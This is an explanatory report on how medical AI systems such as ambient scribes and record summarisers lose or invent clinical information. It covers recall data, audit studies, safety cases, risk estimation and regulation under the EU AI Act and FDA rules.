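*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Manufacturers recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half within about 15 months of authorisation.

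Of the devices that combined software with hardware, 12.1% were recalled, compared with 2.1% of software-only devices. Of the 31 devices with reported use problems, 12 had been recalled (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). After adjusting for other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with use problems were recalled at 3.3 times the rate of other devices, but the 95% credible interval (0.97 to 10.71) includes no effect. The association also doesn't show that use problems caused the recalls, because a serious fault can lead to both reports and a recall.

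The study can't show how many recalls involved lost input, because none of the problem categories it analysed is specific to that. The closest category is communication, which covered ten devices, five of which were recalled. A truncated record could equally have been classified under software, output or use.

### Three places where a scribe can lose information

AI scribes allow more direct measurement, because researchers can compare the note with the consultation. Suppose a patient tells the doctor, "I can't take penicillin." The microphone may miss the sentence because someone is typing. Speech recognition may turn "can't" into "can", or invent words during a pause, as Whisper does. Or the transcript may be right, but the model that writes the note may leave out the allergy. In all three cases the doctor receives a tidy note with no penicillin allergy.

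A study that compares notes with the scribe's own transcripts can detect only errors made in turning the transcript into a note. To find transcription errors, researchers need the recording or an accurate transcript made independently. If the microphone missed something that was said, they need an account from someone who was in the room.

*Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six scribes on recordings of four simulated consultations, comparing their transcripts with verbatim ones and their notes with notes written by doctors. Two scribes often couldn't tell more than two speakers apart, and their notes then attributed a third person's statements to the patient. If a mother mentioned her own allergy during her son's appointment, this error could put it in his record. Another scribe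 produced an excellent transcript but consistently left relevant social history out of the note, so it lost the information when writing the note.

Transcript quality was a poor guide to note quality. Two scribes with slightly flawed transcripts still wrote notes that the researchers rated excellent. All six scribes omitted something, but the study recorded only whether each type of error occurred at least once, so it doesn't give error rates. The researchers added background noise and interruptions, but they played clean recordings, so we learn little about how well the scribes would pick up a quiet patient across a room.

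### A census of 565 notes

*One note in three*, by the researchers who built the omission benchmark described earlier, is the most detailed account of errors in deployed scribes. In 2026 they ran 142 consultations through three commercial products. One product wrote two versions of each note, which gave 565 notes. None of the consultations involved a real patient. Some were recordings of real clinicians with actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves.

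The count had three stages.

1. A model searched every note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors.
2. The same model discarded those it considered unimportant, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different families checked each remaining error against the full transcript. Their instructions were to reject it if they could reasonably do so, and a third model settled disagreements. They accepted 618.

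These 618 findings appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6%). Many were duplicates, and the researchers estimate that the findings represent about 265 distinct errors. The products had no access to a patient record, which would often supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.

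The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medication. In one note, the maximum dose of paracetamol was half what the doctor had said. In another, ibuprofen had become nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who trusted that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

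Scribes also invented details to fill other gaps, much as models described images that never arrived. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note gave it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Two of the products also recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. During one of these calls, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included an examination section describing a rash. The researchers didn't count how often the scribes correctly flagged missing information, so these cases don't show how often scribes invent details when something is inaudible.

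The products received the consultations in different forms, which helps locate some of the errors. Scribe A received transcripts, while Scribes B and C received replayed audio. All 53 findings in the group about dropped diagnoses came from Scribe A. In one, the doctor told the patient it was probably gastroenteritis, but the note left this out. The transcript contained the doctor's words, so Scribe A must have lost the diagnosis while writing the note. Scribe C changed the skin cream Cetraben to cetirizine, an antihistamine, and that error may have happened while transcribing the audio or later.

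Scribe A had failures in 21.3% of its notes, compared with 40.4% for Scribe B and 42.3% for Scribe C. The products differ in their note-writing software as well as their transcription, so either or both could explain the gap. Giving one product the same consultations both as audio and as accurate transcripts would separate the two effects.

### How much the rate depends on the reviewer

The researchers reviewed the possible errors in 115 of the notes again under different rules. The table shows how much this changed the result.

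| Review | Possible errors accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to reject if reasonable | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, same instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, told to accept anything worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes could support a headline of "one in four has an error" or "nearly all have errors", depending on what counts as an error. A hospital that wants to know how often notes could endanger patients needs a definition that counts only potentially harmful errors, while a doctor who wants every detail right needs one that also counts minor errors.

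Two clinicians also checked samples of the findings without knowing which errors the models had accepted. A physician on the research team agreed with 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an independent clinician agreed with all 12 they reviewed. However, they also judged all 13 rejected errors in their samples to be genuine. The strict rule therefore probably excludes many real errors, but clinicians may also tend to agree with whatever error they are asked to check.

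### Why other studies report different rates

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI scribe in real use at the University of California, Davis. In the summer of 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used it to draft 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of them. They found that 18% of the assessed notes had omissions, 11.5% had invented content, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

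The physicians had been in the room, so they could have noticed something that the microphone missed. But they assessed the notes a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and the study doesn't report that they checked the notes against recordings or transcripts. A physician who had forgotten a remark by then would have had difficulty noticing that it was missing. The study also defined an omission as information the physician would have included, so one physician might have counted a missing detail as an omission when another would not.

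A third kind of study counts sentences instead of notes. In a study affiliated with a scribe vendor and described in *One note in three*, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors evaluate 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of the note sentences, and 3.45% of the transcript sentences were missing from the notes.

These percentages are much lower than 31.3%, but they could describe notes of similar quality. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of being invented, a 20-sentence note would contain at least one invention about 26% of the time (1 − 0.9853²⁰). Real errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations, so the share of notes affected would be lower. If a consultation has 100 sentences that belong in the note and 3.45% are left out, the note is missing three or four of them.

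| Study | What reviewers compared the note with | Stages it can observe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One note in three* | A transcript of the consultation | Writing for Scribe A, transcription and writing together for B and C | 31.3% of notes had a verified failure |
| Taylor and colleagues | The physician's knowledge of the visit | All three, without telling them apart | 18% of notes had an omission, 11.5% had invented content |
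| Asgari and colleagues | The transcript, judging by how they counted omissions | Writing | 1.47% of note sentences invented, 3.45% of transcript sentences omitted |
| Ha and colleagues | A verbatim transcript and doctors' notes | Transcription and writing, separately | All six scribes omitted something |

The census found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, so it and the Davis pilot differ less on omissions than on their headline figures. The agreement could be a coincidence, because the two studies defined an error so differently. Other audits cited in *One note in three* found that omissions made up 54 to 86% of all errors, compared with 23.1% in the census. Part of the gap probably comes from the strict rule, under which reviewers often rejected an omission because the note mentioned the same fact elsewhere.

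### How well clinicians catch errors

Scribe vendors and hospitals rely on the clinician to read and correct each note before signing it. The best test of this safeguard would be to plant known errors in notes, as in the audits described earlier. Fox and colleagues cite one such study, by Biro and colleagues (2025), in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Physicians therefore don't seem to share the weakness of automated judges, which are much worse at finding omissions than objective errors. But physicians could still miss most errors of both kinds, so the comparison alone doesn't show that review is reliable.

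Clinicians also seem to report fewer errors than software does on the same notes. *One note in three* cites a preprint from a scribe vendor in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2%. Some of the software's extra findings may have been false alarms, so the true rate could lie between the two figures or outside that range. In related work, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Two clinicians who sign the same note may therefore have checked it to quite different standards.

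How much clinicians edit draft notes is limited evidence of how carefully they read them. In the Davis pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged. Some may not have read the notes carefully, but physicians had no concerns about 68% of the notes they assessed, so many of the unchanged drafts may have been good. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, and personal style could explain much of that range.

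*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures from Hawaii. Clinicians rated 494 notes and judged that 21.1% needed no edits. They rated 82.5% favourably for thoroughness, which included having no critical omissions. These ratings are weak evidence that clinicians' review catches omissions, because a clinician who overlooked one would have rated the note as thorough.

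The FDA reports include one clear case in which review failed. A user planning radiotherapy at home on a small laptop accidentally moved the target area. Nobody noticed during a later review and approval step, and the first treatment went to the wrong place. The reports also describe 11 near misses, in which users caught problems such as overdoses of insulin or radiation before they reached the patient. A reviewer can recognize an overdose from the dose alone, but may have to compare a misplaced target with the original scan to see the error.

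A reviewer who has only the note faces the same difficulty. They may notice a body temperature of 13.7°C, which one scribe in the census recorded as a measurement, or a plan that contradicts the diagnosis, but they have little chance of noticing that the note left out a penicillin allergy the patient mentioned. The doctor who saw the patient may remember the allergy that afternoon, but a colleague who reads the note a year later can't remember a conversation they didn't hear.

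The colleague could check the note against the recording, but many recordings may no longer exist by then. In the Hawaii pilot, the scribe company deleted recordings and transcripts after 30 days. After that, if the note lists no allergy, a reader can't tell whether the patient had none, the doctor never asked, or the scribe dropped the answer.

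## Assurance for medical and other life-critical uses

The doctor who signs a note won't notice every loss of information, so a hospital has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it uses a system. Engineers in fields such as rail and nuclear power base such decisions on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

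### A safety case for an allergy summary

Suppose a large hospital wants a system like the clinic's to summarise patients' records for doctors who are about to prescribe. The hazard is that a summary leaves out a drug allergy and the doctor, with no other warning, prescribes the drug. The safety case might have to support this claim:

When the system summarises a scanned record of up to 200 pages that mentions a drug allergy, it omits the allergy without warning in fewer than 1 in 10,000 summaries.

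The claim doesn't cover allergies that nobody wrote down, or records of 300 pages. If the hospital later wants to summarise longer records, it needs new evidence. The table lists the main ways the claim could fail.

| Cause | Safeguard | Evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sheets go through the scanner together | Codes printed on the pages before scanning | Tests with sheets removed on purpose | Someone left a sheet out of the file earlier |
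| OCR misreads or skips the entry | A second OCR program and a link to the page image | Comparison with pages that people have checked | Both programs miss the same handwriting |
| The harness or server cuts the text | A search for the page codes and a token count from the server | Automated tests just below and above each limit | A fault in the checking program |
| The model leaves the allergy out | A separate search of the full text for allergies | Review of summaries against the original records | Unusual wording, such as "hives after amoxicillin" |
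| The doctor doesn't receive the warning | A warning within the summary's text | Trials with doctors | The doctor skims past it |

The best safeguard is probably to copy critical information without using the model where possible. Many electronic records have a separate allergy field, and the harness can copy that field straight into the summary, so the model can't omit an allergy recorded there. The model still has to find allergies that appear only in letters or handwritten notes, and an empty field may just mean that nobody asked the patient about allergies.

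Two safeguards protect much less if they can fail for the same reason. Suppose the model and the separate search each miss 10% of allergies. If their failures are independent, only 1% of allergies will be missed by both. But both work from the OCR text, so if the OCR program skipped the line about penicillin, both will miss that allergy. The safety case has to show which safeguards would still work for each cause of failure.

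A safety case can also end up justifying a decision already made. In 2006, a fire destroyed the RAF aircraft Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. The hospital could reduce this risk by asking someone outside the project to look for ways the claim could be false.

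### Ranking the causes

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common way to decide which causes need most attention. A team goes through a process step by step, lists how each step could fail, and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence O, severity S and lack of detectability D. A failure that people almost always detect gets a D of 1, and one they will probably miss gets a 10. The product is the risk priority number:

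RPN = O × S × D.

*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies the method, taken from radiotherapy, to an AI system that supports doctors, for instance by marking possible tumours on a scan. These are some of the paper's scores.

| Failure | O | S | D | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network failure during data transfer | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
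| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Model that copes badly with errors or unusual input | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |
| Improper input | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |

Improper input scores only 30, mainly because Mercolli and colleagues expect the resulting output to be fairly obviously wrong. That is reasonable for the wrong type of scan, but a summary with one allergy missing looks normal. If improper input were as hard to detect as the model's own errors, its D would be 10 and its score 100. If it were also as severe as those errors, it would score 160. The example also leaves out checks on data transfer and file format, although Mercolli and colleagues acknowledge that this step may need considerable attention in practice.

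One argument is that even an unreliable AI system can be part of a safe process, because a patient receives the wrong treatment only if the AI is wrong and the doctors fail to notice. This is sound for errors that doctors can recognise, but their review protects much less against omissions unless they also have the original record.

The scores are rough. A failure that happens less than 0.01% of the time gets an O of 1, and one that happens more than 5% of the time gets a 10. O rises tenfold while the frequency rises more than 500-fold, so an RPN of 240 doesn't mean eight times the risk of an RPN of 30. Mercolli and colleagues themselves call the scores subjective and question whether multiplying them makes sense. FMEA is useful for finding neglected causes, but the hospital needs actual rates to estimate risk.

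### Estimating the remaining risk

The expected number of dangerous omissions is

uses × loss rate × share of losses that matter × share undetected.

The values in this example are illustrative and don't describe any real system.

| Factor | Value | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries per year of records with a drug allergy | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share that lose some content | 0.5% | 500 |
| Share of these losses that remove the allergy | 2% | 10 |
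| Share of lost allergies that nobody detects | 20% | 2 |

Two undetected omissions in 100,000 summaries is a rate of 1 in 50,000, which is well within the claim.

The last factor must be estimated from lost allergies rather than from losses in general. Suppose the checks detect 80% of all losses because most are missing pages, but only 40% of lost allergies because an allergy is often a single line. Six omissions then reach doctors instead of two. If the loss rate is also 1% instead of 0.5%, the number rises to 12, and the claim is false. A hospital should therefore calculate the result separately for each cause, using pessimistic values as well as its best estimates.

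### How much testing the claim needs

The hospital could also test the claim directly on records with known allergies. Under the rule of three, n independent trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95% confidence, because if the true rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 5%. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 47,000 in total.

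The trials must be independent. Running 300 records 100 times each gives 30,000 results, but if the OCR program can't read the handwriting in one record, it will probably fail all 100 times. The other 299 records can't show how the program would handle different handwriting. The result also applies only to the conditions tested. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the vendor updates the OCR program or the model provider replaces the model, the old trials no longer fully support the claim.

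Someone also has to check whether each summary was right. At ten minutes per record, 30,000 records would take 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. Software can easily run the page-code check on a million artificial records, because the pages that should arrive are known in advance. But people have to judge whether the model left out an allergy described in unusual words. If they review 600 summaries and find no such omission, the evidence supports only the claim that this kind of failure affects fewer than about 1 in 200 summaries. The million automated tests don't improve that figure, so the safety case needs either a safeguard such as the copied allergy field or a weaker claim.

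### When to stop and hand over

The safety case also needs a rule for what happens when the system can't show that the record is complete. For the allergy summary, the rule could be:

1. The system delivers the summary normally only if it knows the expected number of pages, every page arrived in readable form, the token count matches, and the search for allergies gave a clear result.
2. If a check fails, the software first tries to fix the problem, for example by converting the page again or processing the record in parts.
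3. If that doesn't work, the system withholds any statement about allergies. It tells the doctor that the allergy status is unconfirmed and shows images of the pages it couldn't process.
4. The doctor reads those pages or asks the patient, and records the result before prescribing.

When pages of a medical record are missing, the system should never turn "no allergy found" into "no known allergies", because the second phrase usually means that someone asked about allergies. It can still deliver the parts of the summary that don't depend on the missing pages.

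Stopping too often also causes harm. With the first set of illustrative numbers, suppose the checks detect 80% of losses of every kind and also stop 2% of the 99,500 summaries that lost nothing. They would then stop about 2,400 summaries a year, eight of which involve a lost allergy. At ten minutes per stop, doctors would spend about 400 hours a year on them.

A worse problem is that doctors would find no missing allergy in about 299 of every 300 stops, so they may begin to dismiss the warnings without opening the pages. If they dismiss half of them, doctors would catch four of the ten omissions instead of eight. Reducing false alarms could therefore protect more patients than adding another sensitive check.

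Delay can also be dangerous. A patient with sepsis needs antibiotics quickly, and the doctor shouldn't have to wait for a page to go through OCR again. The doctor needs a way to override the stop while the warning stays on the screen. The doctor may also be able to choose an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin. Before relying on the rule, the hospital could run it in the background for a few weeks to count how often it would have triggered a stop and why.

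### What industrial networks and aviation require

Factories have long sent safety messages, such as emergency stop signals, over networks that may lose or change them. Under the "black channel" approach, engineers assume nothing about the network's reliability and put all the safety checks in the devices at each end. Saltzer and colleagues applied the same principle to copying files. The international standard IEC 61784-3 lists the errors that the checks have to cover. The table gives the main countermeasures, each with an equivalent error in a patient record.

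| Transmission error | Main countermeasures | Equivalent in a patient record |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Checksum | A dose changes from 5 mg to 6 mg |
| Loss | Sequence number, confirmation of receipt | Page 52 is missing |
| Repetition | Sequence number | Page 51 appears twice |
| Wrong order | Sequence number | A later entry appears before an earlier one |
| Insertion | Sequence number, sender's identity | A page from another document appears |
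| Delay | Time stamp, time limit | Last month's medication list arrives as the current one |
| Masquerade | Authentication | An unverified note looks like a laboratory report |
| Wrong address | Identity of sender and receiver | The record belongs to another patient |

If a check fails, the receiving device switches to a safe state, which for a machine usually means stopping. The standard also limits the risk that communication may add. Under the broader standard IEC 61508, a safety function at integrity level 3 must average fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one every 10 million hours. Communication should normally account for no more than 1% of that limit, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

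The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) classifies aviation data as routine, essential or critical, according to the harm an error could do. The position of a runway threshold is critical, because a wrong value could well contribute to a crash. Older ICAO rules set maximum error rates of 10⁻³ for routine data, 10⁻⁵ for essential data and 10⁻⁸ for critical data. Newer rules instead describe the procedures each class needs. ICAO defines integrity as assurance that a value has not been lost or altered since its origin or last authorised change. It defines completeness separately, as confidence that all the data needed for the intended use is present.

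Much of this applies to medical AI. A hospital could classify allergies as critical and a patient's former address as routine, and focus most of its checking on the critical items. It can also number pages, verify the patient's identity, set a maximum age for data and define a safe state.

Engineers can justify error targets such as 10⁻⁹ for copied text because a 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in 4.3 billion, but this reasoning doesn't apply to steps that change the form of the text, such as OCR and summarization. Those steps are supposed to change the data, so a checksum can't show whether they preserved the meaning. Their errors also aren't random like electrical noise, since the same difficult page may fail every time. A hospital can use checksums for copied text, but it needs tests with people for any step that has to preserve meaning.

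### Medical-device law and the EU AI Act

The main rules differ in when they apply and whether they are binding.

| Rule | Application | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Since May 2021 | Binding |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk medical devices | From 2 August 2028 | Binding |
| US Quality Management System Regulation | Since 2 February 2026 | Binding |
| FDA draft guidance on AI-enabled devices | Published January 2025 | Not binding |
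| Post-market surveillance rules in Great Britain | Since 16 June 2025 | Binding |
| NHS clinical risk standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 | In force in England | Mandatory for health software within their scope |

The AI Act has the most specific duties, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives its amended text. The data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system must be as complete and free of errors as possible. The duty is weaker for the data the system receives in use. A hospital that controls this input must ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative". That wording suits a large dataset better than one patient's record, which can be representative even if a page is missing.

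The Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It lists backups and fail-safe plans as optional ways to achieve this. Systems must automatically log events relevant to risks and monitoring, and the provider and the hospital must each keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The Act specifies which input data to log only for certain biometric systems, so a medical system could probably comply without storing its exact prompts. Staff must be able to override the system and stop it in a safe state. The hospital must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

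None of these articles explicitly requires a completeness report for each output. The closest requirement is to describe, in the instructions for use, any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy. A length limit that removes the end of long records seems to be such a circumstance. But a doctor can't learn from the instructions whether a particular patient's record was cut.

The Act also requires tests against metrics and probability thresholds that the provider set beforehand. A vendor could meet this requirement with a claim like the one for the allergy summary, although the Act doesn't specify the threshold.

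Some systems will not be subject to these duties in 2028. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), though a separate provision applies to systems meant for public authorities. Most AI medical devices count as high-risk because an outside body must assess them, but some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A summary tool may not count as a medical device at all, depending on what its maker intends it to do.

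The details may change before 2028. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The others are still in development, and one of them could define what resilience to missing input means in practice. The European Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 where existing device law already gives equivalent protection, and some of the Act's duties may be limited in those areas. A specialist cited by RAPS, a professional body for regulatory affairs, says a separate proposal would move the Act's requirements for medical devices into device law.

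The EU Medical Device Regulation requires software to perform reliably and as intended. It also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk from a single fault, monitor their devices after sale, and report serious incidents. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission has proposed extending the reporting deadline for certain serious incidents from 15 to 30 days.

In the United States, the binding rules cover reports of serious harm and a manufacturer's quality system, including how it validates and corrects a design. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance recommends that makers of AI devices describe the inputs and plan how to monitor performance. The FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical decision support comes closer to completeness reporting, because it recommends that software inform health professionals of missing, corrupted or unexpected input data. This recommendation is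 for software whose makers want to keep it outside device regulation. The FDA revised the 2022 guidance in January 2026, so a vendor should check the current wording.

The UK has no general AI act. Its device regulations cover safety, performance and monitoring after sale. In England, DCB0129 requires the maker of health software to produce a clinical safety case and a hazard log, and DCB0160 requires the same of the organisation that deploys it. A hospital could enter "summary omits a recorded allergy" as a hazard and require a completeness report as the safeguard. The standards allow for this but don't appear to require it. The US and EU device rules are similarly general, so a hospital that wants completeness reports should put them in its contract.

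### Why patient outcomes warn too late

A hospital that relies on patient harm to reveal a fault may not notice one for years. Suppose two summaries a year reach doctors with an allergy missing and nobody detects the omission, and one in 20 of these leads to a harmful prescription. The hospital would have one such case every ten years on average, and someone would still have to trace it to the summary.

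If a software update increased the loss rate tenfold, harm would occur about once a year. The number of summaries with lost content would rise from between one and two a day to about 14 a day, so a hospital that counted missing pages could notice the change within days.

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, compared patient outcomes with operational signals, such as missing inputs and delays, in four AI systems that a large healthcare organisation used for 18 to 24 months. The systems did not change during that time. The outcome became known after one to three days for a system that predicted whether patients would need intensive care. Confirmation took two to eight weeks for a system that supported diagnosis. Missing inputs and delays were visible as soon as each system ran.

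All four systems got worse in use. The one that predicted intensive care ranked patients by risk almost as well in its first six months of use (AUC 0.81) as it had before deployment (0.82). But its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and later to 0.71. A slope below 1 means the risk estimates are too extreme. The decline was much more strongly associated with missing inputs (standardised coefficient −0.42) than with changes in patient demographics (−0.05). The missing inputs included recent vital signs and laboratory results that hadn't arrived yet.

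These are associations from one organisation, so they don't show that the missing inputs caused the decline. Kopanitsa also found that the operational signals changed before or at the same time as performance, so the signals won't always give advance warning. The systems used data with a known list of expected fields, which made missing values easy to count. To monitor scanned records in a similar way, a hospital needs page counts from the source.

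Outcomes still matter, because operational signals would not reveal that a model had received every page but left a patient's allergy out of its summary. Regularly checking summaries against records can catch such omissions without waiting for an injury.

### Who is responsible

The hospital controls the original records and usually the scanning. A vendor controls the conversion program and the harness, and a model provider controls the model and its server. If a page of a record disappears between two of these parties' systems, each party may be able to show that its own software worked correctly.

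Even within hospitals, nobody may be responsible for looking for such faults. For *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 specialists. Most described monitoring as improvised, and nearly all the failures they recounted were found by chance or through ad hoc checks. One recalled a laboratory computer system, which may not have used AI, that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The researchers found participants partly through personal contacts, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. Owens and colleagues also suggest that hospitals may have a reason not to look, since they aren't always liable for harms they claim not to have known about.

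Each party could sensibly be responsible for what it controls. The hospital would supply the expected page count, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and make sure someone is available when the system stops. The vendor would check the path from the scan to the final prompt and produce the completeness report, because it is the only party that handles both. The model provider would return an error instead of cutting a prompt, report how many tokens the model processed, and announce changes in advance. Mercolli and colleagues also argue for shared responsibility and add that a hospital without access to a vendor's risk assessment has to assume the worst.

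The AI Act supports part of this division. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, must have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models and other components, covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. But suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A free model server that silently cuts long prompts could therefore be part of a medical system without such an agreement, and the vendor would have to find the limit through its own tests.

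A hospital can also become the provider, and take on the provider's duties, if its staff build a record summariser on a general chat system and the new purpose makes it high-risk. The company behind the chat system must then help the hospital with information and access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system.

Liability for a patient's injury depends on national law. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, says that liability may extend to the developer and the healthcare organisation as well as the clinician. To settle such a case fairly, a court would need to know where the record of the allergy was lost, and each of the three parties may hold only part of the log. Their contracts should therefore require the same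 request number in all their logs and give the hospital access to the parts it needs after an incident.
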